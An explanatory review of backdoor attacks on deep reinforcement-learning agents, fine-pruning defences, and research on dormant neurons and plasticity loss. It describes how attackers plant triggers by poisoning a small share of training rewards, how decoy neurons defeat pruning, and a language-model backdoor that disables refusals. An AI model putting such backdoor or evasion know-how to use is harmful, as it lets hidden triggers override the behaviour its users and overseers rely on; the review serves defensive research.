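# Dormant neurons, loss of plasticity and backdoor defence in deep reinforcement learning: ReDo and related reset methods

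## Backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road, and after each action it receives a number that rates the result. Training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers over time as large as possible. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, and engineers now use such agents for robot control, drone flight and driving.

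A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Until someone inserts the trigger, the agent flies, drives or plays normally. Over long training, deep reinforcement-learning networks accumulate neurons that hardly respond to ordinary inputs. Researchers have developed methods that reset these neurons to keep the agent able to learn, and such a reset might also erase a backdoor.

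### How an agent learns

The example here is Lunar Lander, a small game from OpenAI's Gym collection in which the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a list of numbers such as the craft's position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground. It then picks an action, which is either to do nothing or to fire one of the engines. The game then gives a reward, which is positive for good progress and strongly negative for a crash. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that turns a state into an action or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

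Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so many algorithms also learn a value function. The value V(s) of a state s is the return the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what the policy does on average in s.

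The agent trains on stored experience. Each step produces a record, called a transition, of the state, the action, the reward and often the next state. The training algorithm uses these records to compute how to change the network.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the deep Q-network (DQN), an influential algorithm, on seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network estimates Q for every action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A replay memory holds the most recent million frames. The algorithm draws small random batches from it and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

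*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several training passes over that batch, and then collects a new one. A learned value function is used to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than expected, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. PPO also limits how far a single update can go. At the usual setting, the training objective stops increasing once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the batch was collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. *Angel or Demon*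 (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments studied backdoors and resets together, used PPO for its main agents.

With either algorithm, the agent generates its own training data, so the data change whenever its behaviour changes. In DQN the targets change too, because they are computed partly from the network's own estimates. Training on changing data or targets can lead to loss of plasticity, where the network becomes less able to learn from new data or targets as training continues.

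### Neurons and weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of the layer before it, multiplies each by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

$$h = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The result h is the neuron's activation, which the next layer multiplies by the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron therefore does not influence the output if either its activation or its outgoing weights are zero.

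How often a neuron outputs exactly zero depends on its activation function f. DQN uses rectifiers, which turn every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can output zero on one input and be active on another. The PPO agents of Ma and colleagues (2026) use Tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero only when the sum is zero. These agents' networks are also small, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, compared with 256 in the last hidden layer of the Atari network.

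Training changes only an agent's weights, so anything the agent learns, including a backdoor, exists as a pattern in those weights. A defender therefore cannot remove a backdoor by finding and deleting a line of code.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor's trigger is the change to the agent's input that activates it. In Lunar Lander, this can be as small as a false reading from the sensor that detects whether the left leg has touched the ground. A clean state is an input without the trigger, and a triggered state is the same input with it. The target action is what the attacker wants the agent to do in a triggered state.

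Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a Lunar Lander agent with a backdoor whose target action was to fire the main engine. Without the trigger, the agent averaged 244 points per episode, which is a good landing. With the trigger active, the average fell to −883, far below the −175 scored by a policy that chose actions at random. The backdoored agent did worse than random because it crashed by repeating the same wrong action at every step, whereas random actions vary. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright, the trigger lowered the score from −138 to −1,379, about as bad as the random policy's −1,410.

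*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes two aims of a backdoor attack. The agent must reliably take the target action when it observes the trigger, and it must otherwise perform as well as an agent nobody has tampered with. The second aim makes backdoors hard to find, because ordinary testing covers only states without the trigger.

Some backdoors switch the agent to a different policy, for instance one that drives to another destination. Others respond only to a sequence of events. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers made up of an opponent's moves over tens or hundreds of time steps. Research on resets has mostly dealt with a simpler type, in which one trigger causes one action.

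To plant a backdoor of this type, the attacker tampers with the experience from which the agent learns. In a small share of the transitions the state contains the trigger, and an altered reward makes the target action look profitable there. The learning algorithm then does its normal work and links the trigger to the action, as it would link any other feature of a state to an action that pays. Four attacks recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how they choose the rewards and the moments to tamper with:

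- TrojDRL is the oldest. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented it as the first training-time trojan attack on deep reinforcement-learning agents, and it uses fixed rewards.
- BadRL, from Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, tampers only with the few states in which the target action would cost the agent most, and fits the trigger to the state.
- SleeperNets, the attack of Rathbun and colleagues, alters the record of an episode after the episode has ended, with rewards that depend on how much the states are worth.
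- UNIDOOR, from Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, monitors the agent during training and adjusts the altered reward as it goes.

An attacker can implant a backdoor by tampering with very little of an agent's training data. Kiourti and colleagues changed 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. A plausible reason, given by Ma and colleagues in the UNIDOOR paper, is that the backdoor is a much easier task than the real one. The agent only has to learn one fixed response to one signal, whereas landing a spacecraft takes a long sequence of well-judged actions.

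### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger occurrences on which the agent takes the target action. If $\tilde{s}_i$ is the triggered state at the i-th of N occurrences and $a^\dagger_i$ is the target action, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(\tilde{s}_i) = a^\dagger_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Where actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, an action counts as a match if it lies within a small distance of the target.

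Benign task performance (BTP) is the agent's return without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. With G for the average return over the test episodes, $B_l$ for the return of a random policy and $B_u$ for the target performance,

$$\text{BTP} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{G - B_l}{B_u - B_l},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. If 244 were the target in Lunar Lander, an agent that averaged 35 points would have a BTP of about one half.

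Attack success rate (ASR) does not measure harm, because a single wrong action can end an episode while a hundred at harmless moments may change nothing. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that the success of an attack in reinforcement learning should be measured by lost return as well as ASR. Kiourti and colleagues also reported the performance gap between the trojaned agent and a normal one, and the number of consecutive triggered states before the agent lost a life.

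A clean agent can also have an ASR above zero, because the target action is sometimes the right one. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, a clean agent pushes right much of the time, so an ASR of 0.5 is weak evidence of a backdoor. A low ASR after a defence can also mean that the attack never took hold. UNIDOOR (Ma et al.) compares reward schemes and reports that, with no defence in place, TrojDRL's fixed rewards reached an ASR of 0.98 on CartPole but only 0.41 on Lunar Lander. Measuring a defence's effect therefore requires a comparison with the same attack on an undefended agent. Computing ASR also requires the trigger, which a real defender usually does not have.

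BTP measures performance only in clean states. A competent attacker tries to keep it high, so a high value is not evidence that the agent is safe. Because BTP is an average, it can also hide rare failures.

ASR and BTP have to be read together. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, TrojDRL's rewards produced an ASR of 0.995 but a BTP of only 0.44, so the agent was too poor to deploy. With BadRL's rewards, the agent performed well (BTP 0.98), but the backdoor rarely worked (ASR 0.11). Damaging the network can also lower ASR, so a reset is a useful defence only if ASR falls while BTP stays high.

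### Who controls the training

Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two settings. With injection from scratch, the attacker plants the backdoor while the agent's provider is first training it. The provider controls the training: it chooses the algorithm and the network, and decides whether to add any plasticity intervention, meaning a change to training or architecture that should prevent loss of plasticity. The attacker only corrupts the experience. (In a harsher variant, which Kiourti and colleagues also consider, the provider outsources training and the contractor is the attacker.)

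In post-training injection, the attacker downloads a finished agent, trains it further on corrupted experience and publishes it again. Because the attacker controls the training that inserts the backdoor, they could switch off ReDo, a method that periodically resets dormant neurons, if the provider had built it in. According to Ma and colleagues (2026), this would have a negligible effect on the agent's performance. Some other interventions are harder to remove because the network stops working properly without them.

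The second setting is realistic because training an agent takes a great deal of interaction with the environment, careful reward design and much tuning. According to Chen and colleagues, practitioners increasingly take pre-trained agents from vendors and public repositories instead. The recipient could reset some of the agent's neurons before using it, but only with access to the weights, and some vendors only let customers send inputs and see outputs.

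Planting a backdoor seems to be harder in a trained agent than in an untrained one, at least on some tasks. Across six Gym tasks with a single backdoor, UNIDOOR's attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.87 when the attack began with an untrained network and 0.75 when it began with a trained one. ASR fell on three of the tasks and rose slightly on the other three. Ma and colleagues attribute the overall decline to loss of plasticity, because a network that has trouble learning anything new also has trouble learning a backdoor. If they are right, a method that restores plasticity could help the attacker as well as the agent's owner.

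### Where a backdoor might sit

The case for resets as a defence rests on the idea that a backdoor may sit in neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. A backdoor must not interfere with the agent on clean states but must change its behaviour on triggered ones, and the simplest arrangement would be a few neurons that do little until the trigger appears. Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. In a backdoored agent they examined, neurons strongly tied to the backdoor tended to have only weak relevance to the ordinary task. However, neurons with weak relevance can still be active, and the trigger could also work through neurons that the agent uses all the time, which a method that looks for idle neurons would miss. The defence also depends on whether resetting idle neurons removes a backdoor that does sit in them.

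## Pruning neurons that are silent on clean inputs (2018)

Researchers first tested removing idle neurons as a backdoor defence on classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a network and worries that the company has added a backdoor. The user has the trained network and some clean inputs that the company has never seen, but does not know the trigger.

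Earlier work had found that inputs with the trigger activate some neurons that clean inputs leave at zero. Liu and colleagues found such neurons in two networks of their own, one for face recognition and one for speech recognition. Their explanation is that a large network has more capacity than its task needs, and the backdoor uses the spare neurons. If so, a defender could disable the backdoor by deleting (pruning) those neurons, and lose little accuracy on the real task.

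### How fine-pruning works

The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring accuracy on clean inputs each time.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments).
4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little further on clean data, to recover the lost accuracy.

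Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where each neuron detects one pattern across the whole input. Removing neurons there changes the network's behaviour more than removing neurons in earlier layers.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, so neither accuracy nor the attack success rate (ASR) changed. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and ASR fell while accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that the real task needed, and accuracy fell too. A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot tell when the second phase is over, so pruning continues until accuracy falls. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, ASR dropped sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons.

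### The 2018 results

The face network recognised 1,283 people, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. It identified anyone who wore them as one person chosen by the attacker. The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording shifted its answer to the next digit. The third network sorted traffic signs into three types, and a Post-it note on a sign led it to pick a wrong type. The table gives ASR in percent:

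| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

The attack on traffic-sign recognition succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer, so its ASR is the share of the network's accuracy that the trigger removed. Causing any error is easier than causing a specific one, which may be why more than a quarter of the effect remained after fine-pruning. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it on traffic signs. Fine-tuning took a few minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

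### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

Fine-tuning alone left the traffic-sign backdoor almost untouched. Liu and colleagues explain this by the way training updates a network. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how the network's error L would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight in proportion. Take a neuron with inputs $x_i$, incoming weights $w_i$, sum z and activation h = f(z). Let $v_k$ be its outgoing weight to neuron k in the next layer, whose own sum is $z_k$. The gradients are

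$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \left(\sum_k v_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\right) f'(z)\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}$$

For a rectifier, the output h and the slope f′(z) are zero whenever z is negative, so the gradients for the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights are also zero. If z is negative on every clean input, plain gradient descent on clean data never changes these weights, and the neuron can still respond when the trigger appears.

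The face network does not fit this argument well. Liu and colleagues found neurons in it that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, yet fine-tuning alone lowered ASR from 100% to zero. This may be because fine-tuning still changes the layers before and after a silent neuron, which can alter the neuron's input or the effect of its output.

The argument is also weaker for the Tanh agents of Ma and colleagues (2026), because Tanh is steepest when a neuron's weighted input is zero. If a Tanh neuron stays near zero on clean inputs, its outgoing weights hardly change, but its incoming weights can still receive a sizeable gradient. Fine-tuning may therefore change idle neurons in these agents that it would miss in a ReLU network.

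### An attacker who expects pruning

Pruning alone can also fail if an attacker who controls the training makes the backdoor and the real task use the same neurons, and leaves the others as decoys. Liu and colleagues built such networks to test their own defence. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the pruned layer were silent on both clean and triggered inputs. Pruning removed these decoys first and then began to damage the task. By the time ASR fell, accuracy on clean inputs was already below 23%. In the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% without decoys.

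However, fine-tuning can change a backdoor that shares neurons with the task, because clean inputs activate those neurons and they receive gradients. Liu and colleagues therefore combine fine-tuning with pruning, which removes a backdoor in silent neurons, so the defender does not have to guess which kind of attack to expect. Against the attacker who expected pruning, fine-pruning brought the attack success rate to zero on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone also brought it to zero on faces, but only to 52% on speech and 42% on traffic signs.

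This attacker, however, had prepared only for pruning, not for pruning combined with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning never removes the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase the backdoor, because fine-tuning then amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much is needed. ReDo makes a related change by redrawing the incoming weights of dormant neurons, but it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

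### Do the backdoor and the task use separate neurons?

Pruning works only if the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs barely activate. Later tests showed that this is often false, even when the attacker has not tried to make the backdoor share neurons with the network's normal behaviour.

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a network to detect attacks in internet traffic, with a backdoor that let marked attacks pass as harmless. This network resembles a small reinforcement-learning agent more than an image classifier does, because its input is a list of numbers and each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Pruning the least active neurons did not remove the backdoor. The researchers then measured how closely each neuron's activity correlated with the trigger's presence. Many correlations were intermediate,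 and pruning did not remove the most correlated neurons first. If separate neurons had handled the backdoor, the correlations would have been close to either 0 or 1, and pruning would have removed the neurons close to 1 first. Correlation does not prove that a neuron contributes to the backdoor, but together with the failed pruning it suggests that most neurons served both the backdoor and normal attack detection.

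Veldanda and Garg (2020) re-tested fine-pruning, which Garg had helped develop. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, they planted the sunglasses backdoor again but varied ordinary training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. With some settings, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons, and fine-pruning lowered ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Across nine backdoors of various types, it lowered ASR below 20% for only one. Whether clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons can thus depend on training settings that are unrelated to the backdoor and that someone who downloads a network may not know.

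*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) offers a reason why some backdoors share neurons with the task. Its attack leaves the labels of the training examples correct, so the network has to learn the trigger with the neurons that clean examples already use. The paper tested networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and pruning did not consistently lower their ASR. But in Veldanda and Garg's tests, fine-pruning suppressed only one backdoor, cutting its ASR from 100% to about 15%, and that backdoor also came from correctly labelled examples. The two results are hard to compare because *Temporal Poisoning* left out the fine-tuning step.

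With some backdoors, pruning harms the task more than the attack. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) studied image classifiers in which the attacker can choose the wrong answer for each input. At every level of pruning, the attack success rate fell considerably less than accuracy on clean inputs.

Where a backdoor sits in a network can also depend on what it does. In language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that pruning could single out a backdoor that stops the model from refusing requests. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as spread out as the model's general ability. Removing half of the prunable components lowered that backdoor's ASR from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.58 to about 0.44. These experiments removed whole components or individual weights, so they are evidence about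 where backdoors sit but do not test the rule Liu and colleagues used.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-pruning itself on models that write image captions, with mixed results. In LLaVA-1.5, fine-pruning lowered the ASR of a backdoor triggered by a small patch from 99.4% to 0.6%, while fine-tuning alone lowered it only to 98.4%, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. In Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning alone worked better against the same type of attack, leaving an ASR of 59.0%, compared with 96.9% after fine-pruning. In LLaVA-1.5, a trigger blended into the whole image still worked 86.9% of the time after fine-pruning.

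Yang and colleagues removed all of these backdoors with a different method. They compared the weight changes from the backdoored model's last training with those that clean training produces, and cancelled the few directions of change that did not match. A direction can involve many neurons, so a backdoor may be separable from the task even if no neurons serve only the backdoor. A method that selects whole neurons would then miss it.

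Fine-pruning has also had successes since 2018. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that it was a viable defence for code-completion models, although one attack partly survived. The defence pruned the least active 4% or 8% of neurons and then fine-tuned the model on 3 GB of clean code. Pruning 8% instead of 4% made no difference to most of the attacks, so the fine-tuning may explain much of the effect. Few defenders have that much clean data, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset can seriously harm performance.

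In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) placed backdoors in the dormant neurons of language-model agents but did not settle whether a given pruning rule removes them.

### Tests on agents and world models

In reinforcement learning, fine-tuning alone has done little against backdoors. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes agents that play competitive games and start to lose when they face the trigger. Further training on 1,000 normal episodes raised their win rates against the trigger by 6.8% to 15.2% in three of four environments and lowered the rate in the fourth. Another 500 rounds of training changed almost nothing. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), which covers a different attack, 64,000 further training steps against normal opponents reduced the trigger's success rate by only 5%.

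*BACKDOORL* attributes the failure to how seldom the trigger occurs in normal play. This differs from the zero-gradient argument because the neurons behind the backdoor may be active in normal play and receive gradients, but nothing in the training data shows that the response to the trigger is wrong. If they are active, pruning silent neurons would not help.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested fine-pruning on a world model, a network that turns a camera image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after an action. In their first setting, a planner uses these predictions to compare many sequences of actions and carries out the one predicted to come closest to the goal. The attacker supplies the world model and the victim provides everything else. The main test used a simulated two-joint arm, with a red patch in the image as the trigger.

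The actions here are lists of continuous numbers, so Riaño and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the attacker's target action. A step counts as a success for the attacker if the cosine is above 0.8, meaning the two actions point within about 37 degrees of each other. They also measure how often the agent completes its task with and without the trigger.

They pruned the 10% of units in the prediction network that were least active on clean data, and then fine-tuned the model. The share of triggered steps that followed the attacker's direction fell from 95% to 38.7%. But the agent completed its task only 7% of the time when triggered, compared with 82% without the trigger, so the attacker could still make it fail despite having lost much of the control over how it moved. The patch accounts for some of the drop in success, because it also lowered the success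 rate with a clean world model from 81% to 52%, but most of the drop came from the backdoor.

The pruning step contributed almost nothing, since fine-tuning alone brought the share of steps down to 39.2%. Riaño and colleagues argue that the trigger sends the model into internal states that clean data never reach, so training on clean data does not correct the predictions there. The amount of pruning may also matter. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of a layer before ASR fell sharply, and a cut of 10% may have removed only unused neurons. The test therefore provides little evidence about heavier pruning.

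The defence did worse in the second setting, where the victim trains a new policy on situations generated by the world model. With a simulated walking robot, every triggered step still followed the attacker's direction after fine-pruning. The robot's return was 947 without the trigger and 42 with it. The same trigger had no effect on a robot trained with a clean world model. Riaño and colleagues also tried stronger fine-tuning without pruning. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoor kept working. At 0.003, the gap between clean and triggered returns disappeared, but the clean return fell from 952 to 648. With less clean data, the higher rate reduced the clean return to 52.

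## How neurons become dormant in deep reinforcement learning (2020–2026)

Liu and colleagues looked for silent neurons because they suspected that backdoors used them. Researchers in reinforcement learning found similar neurons while studying why agents often stop improving, or get worse, after long training.

### Loss of plasticity

A network has lost plasticity if it learns a new task less well than a fresh network would. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a measurement. Take one network that has already trained on a series of tasks and another with random weights, and train both on the latest task with the same algorithm. If their final errors on that task are $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{fresh}}$, then

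$$\text{loss of plasticity} = L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{fresh}}$$

A positive value means that the earlier training has made the network worse at learning. This is different from forgetting, where a network loses what it learned before.

In reinforcement learning, plasticity can decline even if the game never changes, because the agent's data and training targets keep shifting. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues add in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the true value of each state also changes, since it depends on what the agent will do next. Even under a fixed policy, the targets drift because bootstrapping computes them from the network's own changing estimates.

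### Early evidence (2020–2024)

Igl and colleagues tested whether such changes do lasting damage by training a network to classify images, a task where they could control the changes. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. During the first 1,000 passes over the data they altered the training set, for example by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them. The last 1,500 passes used the correct data. The network then classified its training images almost as well as one trained on correct data throughout, but it did considerably worse on new images.

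In a second experiment, Igl and colleagues varied how useful the features from the first phase were for the second. Almost useless features did little harm. The harm was greatest when the old features were useful but not ideal, apparently because the network kept them instead of learning better ones. If early training had killed neurons, the networks with almost useless features should have performed badly too, so they ruled out dead neurons as the main cause. However, they measured performance on new images, whereas most later work measures whether a network can still fit its training targets.

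Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the features themselves, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. They put the features of many states into a matrix Φ, with one row per state, and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$, which measure how much the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total:

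$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \geq 0.99\right\}$$

When the effective rank is low, the network represents different states in nearly the same way and has trouble assigning them different values. In agents that learned Atari games from a fixed dataset, the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512. It fell faster with more training updates, and performance generally fell with it.

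Kumar and colleagues traced the decline in rank to bootstrapping. The rank still collapsed when they re-initialised the whole network before each round of fitting, but not when they trained it on the returns the agent had actually received. Re-initialising the weights therefore does not prevent this kind of decline if the training targets are still bootstrapped.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lyle, Rowland and Dabney more directly measured networks' ability to learn. They trained networks on one set of targets after another for images of handwritten digits and recorded how well each network could fit them. Small networks fitted later targets less and less well. Wider or deeper networks declined more slowly, and earlier training helped the largest network fit later targets.

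Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues blamed overfitting to the agent's first experiences, which they called the primacy bias. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they periodically re-initialised part or all of the agent's network but kept its replay memory, so that it could quickly relearn what it had lost. Resets raised returns across a wide range of tasks, with both image and numerical inputs. On one task where the bias did not seem to be a problem, each reset briefly lowered performance, but the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets also helped where two standard remedies for overfitting, L2 regularisation and dropout, did not. Because the method replaced good and bad neurons alike, researchers could not tell from the higher returns which part of the network had been at fault.

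These results left some doubt about whether deep learning itself loses plasticity, because so much else can go wrong in reinforcement learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) avoided this problem by using only classification. As the network learned thousands of tasks in a row, built from ImageNet photographs, its ability to learn declined severely. Dohare and colleagues published a later version of this work in *Nature* in 2024. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps re-initialising a few little-used neurons.

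### The dormancy score

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents use all of their neurons. They gave each neuron a score, which is its average activity divided by the average for its layer. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, with activation $h_i(x)$ on an input x drawn from a set D,

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

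A neuron is τ-dormant if $s_i \leq \tau$. At τ = 0.1, for example, a neuron is dormant if it is at most a tenth as active as the average neuron in its layer.

The paper says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under this formula they average 1 and sum to H. If the scores in a layer of 64 neurons did sum to 1, they would average about 0.016, and a threshold of τ = 0.1 would label even a typical neuron dormant.

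A neuron with a low score can still be important, because large outgoing weights can amplify a weak signal. A high score also does not prove that a neuron can learn. Klein and colleagues give the example of a Tanh neuron whose output is always close to 1, which has a high score but barely distinguishes between inputs and receives almost no gradient. They call such a neuron saturated rather than dormant.

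### What makes neurons dormant?

Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 in their experiments on the causes of dormancy, so a neuron counted as dormant only if it output zero on every input in the sample. They first tracked the percentage of dormant neurons in DQN agents on two Atari games, Demon Attack and Asterix, and it rose steadily during training. It also rose in DrQ(ε), a more data-efficient relative of DQN, and in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, on simulated robots. The rise therefore occurs with more than one algorithm and type of task, although these observations do not explain it.

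To test whether changing targets could cause dormancy, Sokar and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With fixed labels, the share of dormant neurons fell over time. When they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes, the share rose, jumping sharply at each reshuffle. The images were the same in both cases, so changing targets are enough to make neurons dormant.

Reshuffling every label at once is a much more abrupt change than an agent normally faces, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. Sokar and colleagues avoided this problem in their next experiment by using the targets that reinforcement learning itself produces. They trained agents offline, on a fixed dataset of past play, so that an agent's behaviour could no longer change its inputs. Dormant neurons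 still accumulated, but their number fell when the targets were random and fixed. Dormancy therefore doesn't require changing inputs, and its main cause appears to be changing targets.

Klein and colleagues note that other researchers disagree about the role of targets. Elsayed and Mahmood argue that changing the labels should require only a new output layer, whereas changing the inputs may force the network to relearn its features. On that view, changing the inputs should damage plasticity more. The offline experiment is good evidence about what makes neurons dormant, but it does not show what causes every form of plasticity loss.

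The replay ratio is the number of training updates per environment step, and DQN normally uses 0.25. At higher ratios, more neurons also became dormant and performance dropped. Sokar and colleagues found the correlation strong but did not consider it proof that dormancy caused the drop. Klein and colleagues think a high replay ratio amplifies plasticity loss rather than causing it, because agents also lose plasticity at the normal ratio.

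Three further tests make simpler explanations less likely:

- At a replay ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the number of dormant neurons, but many remained.
- Networks two or four times as wide had about the same percentage of dormant neurons.
- Replacing rectifiers with leaky rectifiers, which pass on 1% of a negative sum instead of zero, reduced dormancy only slightly.

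The last test suggests that the rectifier's zero gradient does not fully explain dormancy. But a leaky rectifier still shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its normal size when a neuron's sum is negative, so a neuron with only negative sums can recover only slowly.

None of these experiments used PPO, the algorithm used to train the main agents in the 2026 backdoor tests. Klein and colleagues report that algorithms with a replay memory, such as DQN, are typically more sensitive to changes in the environment than PPO. Those main agents also use Tanh activations, whose output is almost never exactly zero, so a count at τ = 0 would find practically no dormant neurons in them.

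### Do dormant neurons matter?

Sokar and colleagues next asked whether dormant neurons wake up again. They compared the set X of neurons dormant at one point in training with the set Y of neurons dormant earlier, using the overlap coefficient

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

The overlap increased during training, which suggests that neurons tend to stay dormant. However, the coefficient does not count recoveries directly, because it divides by the size of the smaller set and can equal 1 even if many neurons in the larger set have changed state.

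Agents also performed as well as before when their dormant neurons were deleted during training. Deleting a neuron that outputs zero has no immediate effect, because it contributes nothing at the time. The more informative result is that the agents did not need these neurons later either. As in fine-pruning, the neurons were dispensable for the ordinary task, but nobody checked what they did on unusual inputs such as a trigger.

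Dormancy can still be harmful despite this result, because the unpruned agents had also lost the use of the neurons that pruning removed. For a better comparison, with a network whose neurons still worked, Sokar and colleagues took a DQN agent with many dormant neurons and a randomly initialised network. They trained both to reproduce the outputs of a better agent on the same game, a procedure called distillation. The randomly initialised network kept improving, while the old network got worse and even more of its neurons became dormant.

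The old network had clearly lost plasticity, but dormant neurons weren't its only difference from the fresh one. Its weights had also been trained on millions of frames, which could have made them harder to change. ReDo provides stronger evidence that dormancy itself does harm, because it resets only the dormant neurons and improved DQN's scores on Atari. It helped little or not at all on the simulated robots, perhaps because those networks had more capacity than they needed.

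### Cause or symptom?

Researchers still do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, and Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant neurons cause the loss or merely accompany it.

Networks can lose plasticity without dormant neurons. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues tested dead neurons, feature rank and weight size as possible causes, with largely negative results. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), the model with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, and it kept getting worse after the fifth training cycle although its share of dormant neurons had stopped rising. A model with 53 million parameters lost less plasticity, even though more than 95% of the neurons in one of its layers were dormant.

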